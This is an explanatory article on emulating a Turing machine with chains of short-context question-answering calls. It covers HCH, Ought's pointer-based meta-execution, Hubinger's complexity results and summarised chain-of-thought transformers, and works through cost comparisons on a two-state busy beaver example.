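# Emulating a Turing machine with chained short-context question-answering calls

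## Turing machines, short-context reasoners and the measures of cost

Emulating a Turing machine means reproducing each of its steps on another system. Here that system is a chain of reasoners, either people or language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a text). Each reasoner reads a short question, writes a short answer and forgets everything, and the answer becomes part of the next reasoner's question. The chain can in principle run any program, though how it does so, and how efficiently, depends on where it keeps its intermediate results. The subject belongs to the theory of computation, but most people who have worked on it in this form came to it from AI safety, through a proposal to get careful, powerful reasoning out of many short stretches of human thought.

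### The machine and its six steps

A Turing machine has a tape, a head and a table of rules. The tape is an endless row of cells, each holding one symbol from a finite list. The head stands over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. For each pair of state and symbol under the head, the table gives a symbol to write, a direction in which to move one cell, and the next state. Applying one rule is one step. Alan Turing described these machines in 1936 for computing real numbers digit by digit. De Mol's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Turing Machines* (2018) traces the name to a review that Alonzo Church wrote in 1937.

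The example throughout is a Turing machine with two states, A and B, and two symbols, 1 and 0, where 0 also stands for a blank cell.

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | left | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | left | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | halt |

The machine starts in state A on a blank tape. The starting cell is cell 0, and cells to its left have negative numbers. The machine halts after six steps, leaving four 1s on the tape.

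| After step | State | Head at cell | Cells −2, −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | A | 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 3 | B | −1 | 0 0 1 1 |
| 4 | A | −2 | 0 1 1 1 |
| 5 | B | −1 | 1 1 1 1 |
| 6 | halt | 0 | 1 1 1 1 |

Computer scientists call this six-step machine the two-state busy beaver because no other two-state, two-symbol machine that halts when started on a blank tape runs longer or leaves more 1s. Step 3 changes the state and the head position but not the tape, so anyone continuing the run from there needs to know all three.

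A configuration consists of the machine's state, the position of its head and the contents of its tape at one moment. Each row of the second table is one configuration, and each determines the next. T is the number of steps in a run, six in the example, and S is the number of tape cells the machine uses, four in the example. T can be far larger than S, but if the machine halts, T cannot exceed the number of possible configurations, because a machine that repeated a configuration would loop forever. With two states, four cells and two symbols, there are 2 × 4 × 2⁴ = 128 configurations. The limit on T grows exponentially with S.

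A system is Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine and every input, it can be set up to give the output that the machine would give. To prove this, it is enough to show that the system can emulate one universal machine, which reads the rule table of any other machine from its tape and then behaves like that machine. Turing constructed a universal machine in the same paper. No physical system has an endless tape, so calling a real system Turing-complete means that only its finite storage prevents it from emulating every Turing machine. The definition sets no requirement on speed.

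### Turing's note of instructions

The idea of a relay predates the AI literature on it. In section 9 of his paper, Turing (1936) asked what a "computer" can do, a word that then meant a person who calculates by rule with pencil and paper. He assumed that this person can take in at most some fixed number B of symbols at a glance, so reading anything longer takes several looks. He also assumed that the person has finitely many states of mind, because if there were infinitely many, some would be so close together that the person would confuse them. To illustrate the limit on symbols, he gives the example of a very long paper with a Theorem 157767733443477. A reader who meets that number again has to compare the two occurrences figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil. A relay has the same problem with any label too long for one reasoner to read.

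Turing then replaced states of mind with written notes. The person computing can stop at any time and forget the work, as long as he leaves a note explaining how to continue. Turing imagined someone who "never does more than one step at a sitting", so each note must enable him to "carry out one step and write the next note". The tape and the current note therefore determine how far the work has got at any stage. Turing wrote the two as one string of symbols, the "state formula", which is a configuration with the note in place of the state. Each state formula follows from the previous one by fixed rules, so a machine can write out the whole series and compute whatever the person was computing.

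Turing started with a forgetful person and derived a machine. The constructions in the AI literature start with the machine and emulate it with a chain of short-context reasoners. Turing's argument almost provides these constructions, because it doesn't require the same person to return for each sitting. However, it assumes that the whole tape is available at every sitting. People who communicate only through questions and answers have no shared place to keep the tape, so the main choice in building such a chain is how to handle this.

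### Humans consulting HCH

This AI literature began with *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a short text by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, first posted in January 2016. Christiano imagined a man named Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called the arrangement HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as the best precise definition he had of a person's considered judgment. Nobody can build HCH, but the practical idea was to train a model to predict what a person would answer after consulting the model, in the hope that the result would be as capable as the underlying algorithm while still reflecting the judgment of a prudent human.

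The recursion has to end. One commenter on the post observed that if Hugh passes each question on unchanged, he builds an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. The scheme succeeds if Hugh answers what he can and asks only about smaller pieces of the rest. Christiano accepted that if the questions never end, the definition does not determine a single answer. When reasoners emulate a Turing machine, for example, the question "what does this machine finally output?" gets one step smaller each time a reasoner executes a step, so the questions end exactly when the machine halts.

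The approach then depends on how much the people in the tree can do together when each has only an hour, or a few minutes. Another commenter asked Christiano what ten levels of people could do if each had one day and ten questions. Christiano guessed that they could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if their messages could contain pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus.

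Such a tree looks weakest at serial computation, because each step in a long derivation needs the result of the last and no member of the tree works long enough to see more than a few steps. If the tree could only carry out chains short enough for one person to finish in a sitting, adding people would not help it with longer ones. Emulating a Turing machine is a clean test because the steps are trivial and the chain can be arbitrarily long. Passing the test would not satisfy everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) that he could not see how many "little not-so-bright agents" add up to a powerful understanding unless they are in effect running the code of a general AI that they do not understand. On that view, emulation is the worry, because the human judgment that HCH was meant to preserve plays no part in it.

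Christiano's remark about pointers distinguishes two versions of the scheme. In weak HCH, a message is plain text of limited length. In strong HCH, a message may also contain pointers, short references to stored data or to another agent, which a person can pass on without reading what they refer to. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger treated the human as an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the length of the question, which also limits plain-text messages to polynomial length. He showed that, under this assumption, weak HCH can decide every problem that a Turing machine decides with a polynomial amount of tape. His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), extended this to every problem that a Turing machine decides in exponentially many steps. He also proved that strong HCH can decide every problem that any Turing machine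 can decide.

These are lower bounds for a model that has learned to play its part perfectly. One reader also objected to how the human is modeled. He argued that people have limited resources, whereas complexity classes describe how resource needs grow with the size of the problem. He could solve a small instance of a problem that is hard in general, but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, though that counts as easy. The objection is a good one for anyone who wants to build such a system, because Hubinger's human gets more room to read and write as the question gets longer, while a real person with ten minutes or a given language model does not.

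### What a fixed context can hold

A call is one question put to one reasoner, together with its answer. The context limit, b, is the most text that a reasoner can read and write in a single call. If b is fixed, the reasoner has no outside memory, and whatever it writes becomes its next context, then it is only a finite automaton, a device with a fixed list of states and no tape to write on.

The proof counts the possible contexts. Suppose there are k symbols, including a blank that pads shorter contexts to length b. Then there are k^b possible contexts. The reasoner retains nothing outside its context, so the next context depends only on the present one and on any new symbol that arrives from outside. The reasoner is therefore a finite automaton whose states are the k^b contexts and whose transitions lead from each context to its possible successors.

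The reasoner is therefore limited in two ways. Without new input, it must return to an earlier context within k^b steps and then repeat the same steps forever, just as a Turing machine that repeats a configuration never halts. It also cannot do some simple tasks with a stream of input, such as reading a run of 0s and then a run of 1s, one symbol at a time, and deciding whether the runs are equally long. Among the first k^b + 1 counts of 0s, two must leave it in the same context. If the number of 1s that follows matches one of those counts, the reasoner gives the same answer for both, which is wrong for one of them. A Turing machine can do this task easily by repeatedly crossing off one 0 and one 1.

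At least two papers give this result for language models. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, argue in outline that any fixed model is equivalent to a deterministic finite-state transducer, an automaton that also writes output. Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, states the same limit for a model with a finite context, assuming the model always picks the same continuation for the same text. If the model chooses randomly, the transitions between contexts become probabilistic, but the number of contexts doesn't change.

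The number k^b matters little in practice. A model with 100,000 different tokens (word fragments) and room for a million of them has 10^5,000,000 possible contexts, far more than the number of steps in any computation that anyone will ever run. Memory is the practical limit, because a tape of ten million arbitrary symbols does not fit in that context, however many steps the model runs.

Splitting a task into sub-tasks helps a little, even at fixed b, because each caller keeps its own part of the work while it waits for an answer. Viriyasuthee showed that agents that open a limited number of sub-tasks, wait, and return to the parent task have the same computational power as a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton plus a stack where only the top item is in reach. Such a system can match the 0s against the 1s, but it fails when a third run of symbols has to match as well, because it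 used up the stack on the second. To regain the full power of a Turing machine, the reasoners need an external store, which they can use through pointers.

### Total calls, depth and waiting time

A system that can run any program in principle may still take impractically long to do so. Total calls is the number of calls in the whole emulation. Depth is the length of the longest sequence of calls in which each must wait for the one before. Latency is the time one call takes. Wall-clock time is the time until the final answer, and it is at least depth times latency, however many calls run in parallel. The monetary cost grows with total calls, weighted by how much text each call reads and writes.

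Suppose three calls of ten seconds each simulate the first three steps of the six-step machine. Each call after the first needs the configuration reported by the previous one, so the calls must run in sequence. The total number of calls and the depth are both three, and the answer arrives after thirty seconds. Adding more reasoners would not shorten this time.

Three calls can also count the 1s that the machine leaves behind. One call counts the 1s in the left pair of cells, another counts those in the right pair, and the third adds the two results. The total is still three calls, but the depth is two, so two reasoners working in parallel finish in twenty seconds. Because the left and right pairs are the same, the two counting questions are identical, and a cache (a record of answers already given) can supply the second answer without another call. This reduces the total to two calls and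 leaves the depth at two.

At the scale of HCH, total work and waiting time can differ enormously. A tree with ten levels, in which each person above the lowest level asks ten questions, contains 1,111,111,111 people. At one day each, they do about three million years of work. If everyone asks all ten questions at once, the longest chain of people waiting for one another is ten, and the answer comes back in about ten days. If everyone needs each answer before asking the next question, no two people work at the same time, and the answer takes the full three million years.

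## Proof by construction: passing the whole tape from call to call

The simplest way to run a Turing machine on forgetful reasoners is to put the whole configuration into every question. A reasoner reads the rule table, the state and the tape, applies one rule, and asks the next reasoner about the new configuration.

A general formula for this pattern appears in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a non-profit lab's review of ways to get more out of many short stretches of human work than one worker could deliver alone. H is a worker with fifteen minutes, x is the task and n is the number of calls. For three calls:

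f(x, n=3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost call runs first. Its worker receives the task x, the number of calls still to come (two) and the placeholder "init", because no earlier worker has left a partial answer. Each later worker receives the previous worker's notes instead of "init". For a Turing machine, x is the rule table with the input, and the notes are a configuration. Three calls on the six-step machine return state B, the head at cell −1 and the tape 0011.

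The formula fixes n in advance, but no general method predicts how many steps a machine will take or whether it will halt. If n is too large, the spare workers pass on the halted configuration unchanged. If n is too small, another batch of workers can continue from the unfinished configuration.

Hubinger's 2020 proof about weak HCH uses the same chain but lets the reasoners detect when to stop. A full question has five parts: the problem, the state, the tape to the left of the head, the symbol under the head, and the tape to the right. A reasoner who receives only the problem asks about the starting configuration and returns the answer. A reasoner who receives all five parts executes one step. If the machine halts, the reasoner returns the result. Otherwise, the reasoner asks about the new configuration and returns that answer. The question doesn't include a number for the head's position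 because the split in the tape already shows where the head is.

After the opening call, the six-step machine produces these questions, with a dash for a stretch of nothing but blanks:

| Call | State | Left of head | Under head | Right of head | Reasoner's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | 0 | – | write 1, right, B |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0 | – | write 1, left, A |
| 3 | A | – | 1 | 1 | write 1, left, B |
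| 4 | B | – | 0 | 11 | write 1, left, A |
| 5 | A | – | 0 | 111 | write 1, right, B |
| 6 | B | 1 | 1 | 11 | write 1, right, halt |

The proof that the answer is correct works backwards. The sixth reasoner sees the machine halt and reports four 1s, which is correct. The fifth asks the sixth about the next configuration and returns the sixth's answer, so the fifth is correct too, and the same argument applies to each earlier reasoner. The proof works for any number of steps, as long as the machine halts. Every question must also be short enough for its reader, which is true when the tape stays within the polynomial limit that Hubinger sets for the human.

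### Callers who wait

In Hubinger's version the calls are nested. The first reasoner can't finish until the sixth has answered, so by the end all six calls are open. A program can instead call the reasoners in a loop, passing the configuration each one returns to the next. The loop makes the same calls in the same order, but only one is open at a time.

The proof ignores the time that nested callers spend waiting, as Ought recommends when thinking about the abstract problem. If waiting counted, the whole tree would have to finish within the top worker's fifteen minutes. At a minute per step, an emulation could run for only about fifteen steps, however many workers took part.

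With human workers, the caller's clock could stop until the answer arrives, but the caller could keep thinking in the meantime, which would defeat the purpose of the short time limit. Ought prefers to stop the clock and give the rest of the task to a fresh worker when the answer comes. The fresh worker doesn't know what the previous one had in mind, but Ought thinks this is probably acceptable if workers can leave notes. Alternatively, the caller can write a simple program that combines the answers when they arrive. No human sees the answers in that case, so this doesn't work for tasks that need human judgment, such as weighing the pros and cons of two products.

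For a Turing machine, the combining program only has to return the answer unchanged. Programmers call this a tail call. The caller has no work left, so the system can discard the caller's state. With fresh workers, the same emulation takes more sittings. After the sixth reasoner answers, five more people must copy the answer back up the chain, so six steps take eleven sittings and T steps take 2T − 1, compared with T for the loop.

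### The price of copying

A loop that executes one step per call makes T calls in sequence, so its depth is also T. Each call reads up to S cells and writes up to S cells, so the loop copies at most 2TS cells in total. In the six-step machine, the reasoners read 16 cells and write 19. The total of 35 is below the limit of 48 because the tape starts short.

If a machine runs for 1,000 steps on a tape with 500 cells in use throughout, the reasoners read half a million cells and write another half a million. A computer running the machine directly reads 1,000 cells and writes 1,000, so the chain handles 500 times as much text. At ten seconds a call, the chain takes about two hours and 47 minutes. Nearly all of this work is recopying, since each step changes at most one cell, and the reasoners can make a mistake on any cell they recopy.

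Each reasoner can execute several steps before passing on the tape, so that it copies the tape once per call instead of once per step. Let k now be the number of steps per call, rather than the number of symbols. The chain then makes T/k calls, rounded up, and its depth falls by about a factor of k. With k = 3, two reasoners finish the machine's six-step run and read and write a total of 11 cells instead of 35.

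For the 1,000-step machine, suppose that a reasoner notes each step with one symbol while working, and that the context has to hold the old tape, those notes and the new tape:

| Steps per call | Calls | Cells read and written | Context needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 100,000 | about 1,010 |
| 100 | 10 | 10,000 | about 1,100 |
| 500 | 2 | 2,000 | about 1,500 |
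| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | about 2,000 |

Raising k helps most when k is small, because the notes add up to 1,000 symbols in every row. Once k reaches the length of the tape, copying takes only about twice as much work as the steps, and raising k further mainly requires a longer context. When k is small, the reasoner uses little of the tape. The head can move at most k cells from its starting point in k steps, so a reasoner who executes ten steps needs only 21 cells and copies the other 479 so that the next reasoner will have them.

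The context limit b still limits S. It covers both what a reasoner reads and what it writes, so the tape can fill at most about half of it. Even if a reasoner could read one full context and write another, the tape could not be longer than b. If a machine needs more tape, the chain stops at the first configuration that doesn't fit, and increasing T/k doesn't help. For a fixed b, whole-tape chaining is therefore a finite automaton and not Turing-complete. Ought's example of the same limit is sorting a list of a million elements, which fails because nobody can communicate the list to the first worker.

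Hubinger's theorem puts no limit on the number of calls. A machine with two states and two symbols on 500 cells has about 3 × 10^153 configurations, and it may go through an enormous number of them before it halts. In that case, a person could copy each message in a few minutes, but the whole chain would take too long for anyone to see the answer.

### Models that summarise their own reasoning

A language model that fills its context, writes a summary and continues from the summary alone is a whole-tape chain with a large k. The model acts as each reasoner in turn, and the summary is the configuration. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) proved how much transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, can compute this way. A chain of thought is the text a model writes before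 it answers. In the summarised version, the model writes this text in segments, carrying only a summary from each segment to the next.

For any Turing machine and any tape limit S, the theorem shows that there is a transformer that computes the machine's output on every input for which the machine stays within that limit. Each segment has a length proportional to S, and the total length of all segments is proportional to the number of steps T plus the length of the input. A model that writes one unbroken chain of thought also needs text proportional to T, but it has to keep all of that text in context. The segmented version therefore needs much less context when a long computation uses a short tape.

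In the construction, a summary lists the tape contents, the state and the head position. Between summaries, the model writes one token per step, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. If the model summarises after every step, the total text grows to about T times S, as in the first row of the table above. If it waits too long, a segment becomes longer than the tape. Brösamle and Eckstein make the number of steps in a segment proportional to the length of the summary at its start, which agrees with the choice of k ≈ S from the copying arithmetic.

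The theorem is closer to real models than earlier ones of its kind because its proof uses standard attention (the operation by which a transformer looks up earlier text) and rounded numbers. Most earlier proofs relied on idealised attention or on numerical precision that grows with the length of the context. However, the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the tape limit, so the construction needs a different transformer for each machine and tape limit.

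The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Small transformers were therefore trained to imitate a standard search procedure for Sudoku, to test how far the theory predicts learning. The procedure fills in a cell, follows the consequences and backtracks when it meets a contradiction. The summarising models wrote 512 tokens per segment and then a record of the solver's state. With six layers, they learned the procedure, but networks of the same size that kept everything in one context did badly on puzzles with long solutions. Increasing the single-context networks to eight layers fixed this, whereas doubling the numerical precision made almost no difference.

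A larger summarising model was trained only on puzzles whose solutions took at most 4,096 tokens. It then solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which took between one million and nine million tokens each. At 512 tokens a segment, each of these hardest puzzles required roughly 2,000 to 18,000 handovers, and every handover had to preserve the solver's state. The paper attributes the success to hard Sudokus needing no more space than easy ones, so the segments never had to get longer. A task whose working notes grow as it proceeds would not have this advantage, and the experiment did not test one.

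### Relays that pass on a few bits

Whole-tape chaining sends S cells at every handover. For yes-or-no questions the message can be far shorter, as Cai and Furst found in 1991. In their relays, each reasoner receives the original input, its own number in the sequence and a constant number of bits from the previous reasoner. Vollmer's *A Generalized Quantifier Concept in Computational Complexity Theory* sketches a proof that such a relay can decide every problem that a Turing machine decides with a polynomial amount of tape. Hubinger's first theorem established the same result for weak HCH.

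The proof begins by turning the run into a tree of smaller questions. For example, the machine gets from configuration C to configuration D within eight steps if it reaches some middle configuration from C within four steps and then reaches D within four more. Repeated halving leads to questions about a single step, which anyone can check against the rule table. The original question becomes a huge formula of ANDs and ORs over these checks, and Vollmer rewrites it with one operation, NOR, which is true only when both inputs are false.

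Vollmer's proof uses a trick due to David Barrington to avoid remembering the many partial results that evaluating a deeply nested formula seems to require. The trick represents truth values as permutations of five objects. "False" is the permutation that leaves every object in place, and "true" is the one that moves each object one place round a circle. A fixed product of sixteen permutations, ten of them copies of the two inputs and six constants, equals "true" when both inputs are "false" and "false" otherwise, so it computes NOR. Substituting such products into one another turns the whole formula into one long list of permutations, each of which is either a constant or the result of a single one-step check.

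The relay then multiplies the list from left to right. Each reasoner uses its number to find its permutation, multiplies it into the running product and passes the result on. Five objects have 120 permutations, so seven bits are enough for the message, however long the tape is. The last reasoner answers yes if the product is the permutation that stands for "true".

This method needs many calls because each level of NOR makes the list sixteen times longer. *Branching-time model checking of one-counter processes* (Göller and Lohrey, 2009), which uses the result to show that certain questions about simple programs are hard to decide, gives the number of stages as 2^p(|x|), where |x| is the length of the input and p is a polynomial. The six-step machine's run fits into eight steps, so three halvings are enough. Each halving checks 128 possible middle configurations, which takes seven levels of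 two-way OR and one of AND. That makes 24 levels, or 48 after the translation into NOR, so the method needs 16^48 calls, or about 6 × 10^57, while whole-tape chaining needs six. A more efficient encoding would greatly reduce the number of calls, but it would still grow exponentially with the tape.

For a machine this small, the relay doesn't shorten the message, because each of the 128 configurations also fits into seven bits. The relay does shorten it for longer tapes, but then the length of the reasoner's number becomes the problem. By the same calculation, a reasoner in a relay for the 1,000-step machine on 500 cells would have to read a number about 41,000 bits long to know its place in the sequence, and something outside the reasoners would have to keep count.

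## Proof by construction: passing pointers to a stored tape

Passing the whole tape in each question fails once the tape exceeds the context limit, and well before that the reasoners spend most of their effort copying it. If the tape is instead stored outside the reasoners, each question can include a pointer to it, and a reasoner can look up only the cell its step needs. A fixed context is then enough for a tape of any length, which makes the emulation Turing-complete. The layout of the stored tape matters because the obvious one requires as much copying as before.

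### Messages with closed parts

Ought writes pointers as square brackets in ordinary text. If a worker asks "What is [300] * [5019]?", the next worker sees "What is #1 * #2?", where each label stands for a closed message. She can view #2 to see 5019. She can also leave #1 closed and ask a third worker "Is #1 equal to 1?", passing on a number she has never read. A closed message can contain other closed messages, so one label can stand for any amount of data. Ought gives the example of a novel stored as a linked list, where each message holds a sentence or two and a pointer to the next. A worker receives the whole book as one label and opens as much as she needs.

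Christiano built a scheme called meta-execution from messages of this kind. An agent can view a closed message, create another agent, send an agent a message and see its reply, or send its own reply, which ends its work. As in strong HCH, a pointer can lead to an agent as well as to data. When agent A answers a question, the asker gets a pointer to a new agent who remembers the exchange, while the old pointer still leads to A, who has no memory of it. This requires agents that a computer can copy and restart. With human workers, Ought again gives the same notes to a new person.

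Messages are immutable. A reasoner asked to sort a list returns a pointer to a new list, and the old pointer still leads to the unsorted one. Ought made messages immutable because it wants each worker to simply return whatever helps the agent who asked. If workers could alter shared data, one might disturb a calculation elsewhere in the tree that she knew nothing about, so she could no longer decide what to do by following that rule.

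### Ought's two routes to universality

Ought argues that a system with pointers and repeated calls can compute anything a Turing machine can. In its first argument, each worker executes one step of a simple universal Turing machine and so needs to see only the current location on the tape. Because the head moves both ways, Ought suggests storing the tape as a doubly linked list, in which every cell has pointers to its neighbours.

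The second argument uses Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. A well-known programming textbook contains a Scheme interpreter written in Scheme, and Ought thinks workers could probably carry out its steps without much difficulty. No worker has to read the whole program. To evaluate (2 + 3) × 4, for example, a worker opens the outermost layer and sees a product of two unopened parts. She asks a separate worker for the value of each part, then asks for the product. For a function call, she asks for the value of the function's body and includes a pointer to a table of the variables' values.

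Ought limits the claim to a version of Scheme without definitions and assignments. Assignments are excluded because they change stored values, which must be immutable. Programs can do without definitions because a function can receive itself as an argument, which is enough to write a loop. This smaller language can still express every Turing machine. It also suits human workers better than the first route, since different people can evaluate separate parts of an expression at the same time. However, the number of calls depends on how the program is written, whereas the Turing machine takes one call per step.

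### The trouble with a doubly linked list

Ought's suggested tape does not work with immutable messages, because a message can only contain pointers to messages that already exist. If cell 0 contains a pointer to cell 1, someone wrote cell 1 first, so cell 1 can't contain a pointer to cell 0. Workers who write one message at a time therefore can't build even a two-cell doubly linked list.

Some programming languages avoid this problem by creating all the cells together, but changing one cell still requires rewriting the whole list. If a reasoner replaces the 0 in one cell with a 1, it creates a new cell, and the two neighbours still point to the old one. Both neighbours therefore need new versions, then their neighbours do, and so on to the ends of the tape. For 1,000 steps on a 500-cell tape, the reasoners may have to write half a million cells, as many as in whole-tape chaining. If the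 tape is longer than the context limit, each of these steps also takes several calls.

The list works as Ought describes if the reasoners can overwrite cells. Another of Ought's ideas, a pointer that nobody can copy, would make this safer. A worker who passes the pointer on loses it, and each use replaces it with a new one. Ought proposed this for conversations with an outside user, whose state changes, but it would also suit a tape that only one reasoner needs at a time.

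Another solution is to keep the data immutable and store the tape as a tree. *The Zipper* (Huet, 1997) describes the usual way to update such a tree, copying only the path from the root to the place that changes. A binary tree with nine levels of branching has room for 512 cells, so a step on the 500-cell tape copies about nine nodes instead of 500. Huet considered this copying tolerable for a small structure inside one algorithm but prohibitive for something like a text editor's buffer, and he gave a method that avoids it.

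### Two lists that meet at the head

Huet wanted an efficient way to edit tree-shaped documents in a proof assistant, a program that helps people write formal proofs. In his zipper, the program holds the data where the user is working, and pointers lead outwards from there. He suspected that many programmers had already invented the zipper, but published it because he had not seen it in print.

On a flat tape, the zipper consists of the symbol under the head and two singly linked lists. One list contains the cells to the left of the head and the other contains the cells to the right, both ordered nearest first. When the head moves right, the symbol just written becomes the first cell of the left list, and the first cell of the right list becomes the one under the head. Huet's operations for moving left, moving right and changing the current item each take constant time. He also noted that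 his general version amounts to a "hierarchical Turing machine", in which a tape position can hold a whole tape from a lower level.

In this layout, no stored cell points to the cell under the head, so changing that symbol doesn't require rebuilding the tape. *Performance Analysis of Zippers* (2019) describes the same advantage in a structure in which a program copies the node in focus and shares the rest.

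Each question to a reasoner now contains the state, the symbol under the head, and pointers to the left and right lists. The reasoner finds the rule for that state and symbol, then views the first cell of the list on the side the head moves to. This cell gives the next symbol and a pointer to the rest of the list. If the list is empty, the next symbol is a blank. The reasoner then makes a new cell containing the symbol to write and the pointer to the other list, and asks the next reasoner about the new configuration.

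The table traces the six-step machine. The names c1 to c5 are for the stored cells, and a dash stands for an empty list.

| Step | Question received | Rule | View | New cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 0, –, – | write 1, right, B | right list: empty | c1 = (1, –) |
| 2 | B, 0, c1, – | write 1, left, A | left list: (1, –) | c2 = (1, –) |
| 3 | A, 1, –, c2 | write 1, left, B | left list: empty | c3 = (1, c2) |
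| 4 | B, 0, –, c3 | write 1, left, A | left list: empty | c4 = (1, c3) |
| 5 | A, 0, –, c4 | write 1, right, B | right list: (1, c3) | c5 = (1, –) |
| 6 | B, 1, c5, c3 | write 1, halt | none needed | none needed |

The fifth reasoner opens c4, finds a pointer to c3 and passes it on without opening c3. The final tape has one 1 in c5, one under the head and two in the list that starts at c3, which makes the expected four 1s.

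The fifth reasoner no longer needs c4 after this step, but c4 stays in the store, so anyone who kept the question from step 5 can rerun and check that step. An auditor could record each configuration as four short items, whereas whole-tape chaining would need a full copy of the tape for each.

### Counting views and messages

Meta-execution limits the work with a budget. The first agent starts with a certain number of operations, for example 10^9, and each view or sent message uses one. An agent that sends a message must give the recipient part of its remaining budget, and the recipient returns whatever it doesn't use. Ought describes a similar rule, in which the caller sets a maximum and subtracts what the recipient reports using. An agent with no budget left must reply at once, but it can reply with a request for more.

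On the two-list tape, each step takes one view and one message, so 10^9 operations allow about 5 × 10^8 steps. A reasoner that runs out of budget can reply with the current configuration, and the caller can resume from there with a new budget because the stored cells cannot have changed.

This count assumes that the reasoners know the rule table. If they have to open it through a pointer at every step, each step takes three operations and the same budget allows about 3.3 × 10^8 steps. With Ought's universal machine, the reasoners need to learn only one fixed table, but the machine takes several of its own steps to emulate each step of another machine.

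At each step, a reasoner reads a question of four items, names one pointer to view, sees a cell of two items and writes a new question of five items, counting the two inside the new cell. For 1,000 steps on a 500-cell tape, this reduces the text from a million cells with whole-tape chaining to 12,000 items. The 1,000 calls must still run in sequence, so at the same ten seconds a call, the answer takes just as long.

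The reasoners can make fewer calls by storing a block of k cells in each message and executing k steps per call. In k steps, the head can reach the block on either side of its starting block, but not both, because the nearest cells of those two blocks are k + 1 moves apart. A reasoner therefore needs at most one view per call, and it reads at most two blocks and writes at most two. With k = 10, emulating the 1,000-step machine takes 100 calls and copies at most 4,000 cells, compared with 100,000 for whole-tape chaining at ten steps per call. The budget of 10^9 operations then allows 5 × 10^9 steps.

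Pointers also make a cache much more useful. As Ought points out, a worker who acts without opening a pointer would act the same way whatever is behind it, so the system can reuse her response. In the six-step machine's table, a reasoner who has just received a question sees one of four combinations of state and symbol. Three of them lead to a view, which can show a 0, a 1 or an empty list. There are therefore 4 + 3 × 3 = 13 situations that require a decision, however long the tape or the run. Once people have dealt with all 13, the cache can supply every later decision, serving as the machine's rule table while the store serves as its tape.

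### Written addresses and an honest store

The cache helps only if the questions given to reasoners contain short local labels such as #1 and #2 rather than the actual addresses of the stored cells, such as "cell 48213". With actual addresses, the same question would almost never come up twice, because each question would contain different ones.

Written addresses also get longer as the run continues. Each step creates a cell, so T steps need T different addresses, whose length grows as log T, or as log S if the store reuses the addresses of cells that are no longer needed. This hardly matters in practice, because ten digits are enough for 10^9 steps. In theory, though, a fixed context can express only finitely many different addresses, so the reasoners can reach only a finite part of the store and the whole system is a finite automaton again.

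With opaque labels, a reasoner on the two-list tape sees at most three pointers at once, two in the question and one in the cell it views. The numbering can restart for each reasoner, while the system records what each label refers to. The store still contains the long addresses, but the reasoners never read or copy them.

Opaque labels also prevent some errors. A reasoner who miscopies one digit of a written address sends the next reasoner to the wrong cell, which may look normal. With opaque labels, the reasoner can still confuse the left pointer with the right one, but cannot accidentally refer to an unrelated part of the store.

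Either way, the proof depends on the store returning exactly the message that an earlier reasoner put there. Each reasoner sees only one cell and cannot tell whether the rest of the tape is correct, so a single wrong symbol from the store can make the final answer wrong even if every reasoner follows the rules. Ordinary computer memory is reliable enough for most purposes, but a system in which some agent could gain by altering the data would have to guard against tampering.

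### Hubinger's proof for strong HCH

Hubinger's proof that strong HCH can decide every decidable problem adds pointers to his earlier construction for weak HCH. A problem is decidable if some Turing machine always halts with the correct yes-or-no answer. The question still has five parts, but the tape on each side of the head is now represented by a pointer to a linked list that begins next to the head. No human has to read a whole list, so the tape can exceed the polynomial limit on what a human can read.

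Hubinger specifies doubly linked lists, but the proof never uses the backward pointers. If messages are immutable, keeping these pointers would again require rebuilding the list, so they are better left out. The human then does a constant amount of work at each step, apart from copying the problem statement into the next question. Passing a pointer to the statement would avoid the copying.

The correctness argument works backwards from the last reasoner, as it does for weak HCH, so it applies only if the machine halts. If the machine never halts, a model that answered "accept" to every question along the run would fit the definition, as would one that always answered "reject".

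Under the theorem, each decidable problem has a suitable strategy, but the human still needs to know a program that solves the problem, and the tree does not help to find one. Hubinger also assumes a perfectly trained model, which answers every question as the human would with the model's help, even for configurations that come up only after billions of steps. He allows the model unlimited computation to give these answers, so the theorem does not show how much is needed. If people or language models carry out the strategy themselves, they need one call per machine step.

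### Choosing each action with another tree

Meta-execution also has a level of indirection that the emulation does not need. In the schemes so far, a worker looks at a question and decides what to do, but in meta-execution, as Ought explains it, another tree of workers makes that decision. The system asks this tree "What action should we take in context #1?", where #1 stands for everything the original worker would have seen. The context might be a sentence made up of a closed first word and closed further words, each made up of closed letters. The workers open as much of it as they need and agree on an action, which the system carries out.

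Ought gives two reasons for this arrangement. The system can reuse decisions that don't depend on the whole context, and workers may be protected from text that would make them malfunction if read whole. The second reason fits a guess by a reader named Donovan, who found the extra level confusing. He thought that HCH with pointers mainly makes the system more capable and that the indirection mainly makes it more secure. A Turing machine step gains little from either benefit, because the state and symbol are already short, the cache already works, and such short text is unlikely to make a worker malfunction.

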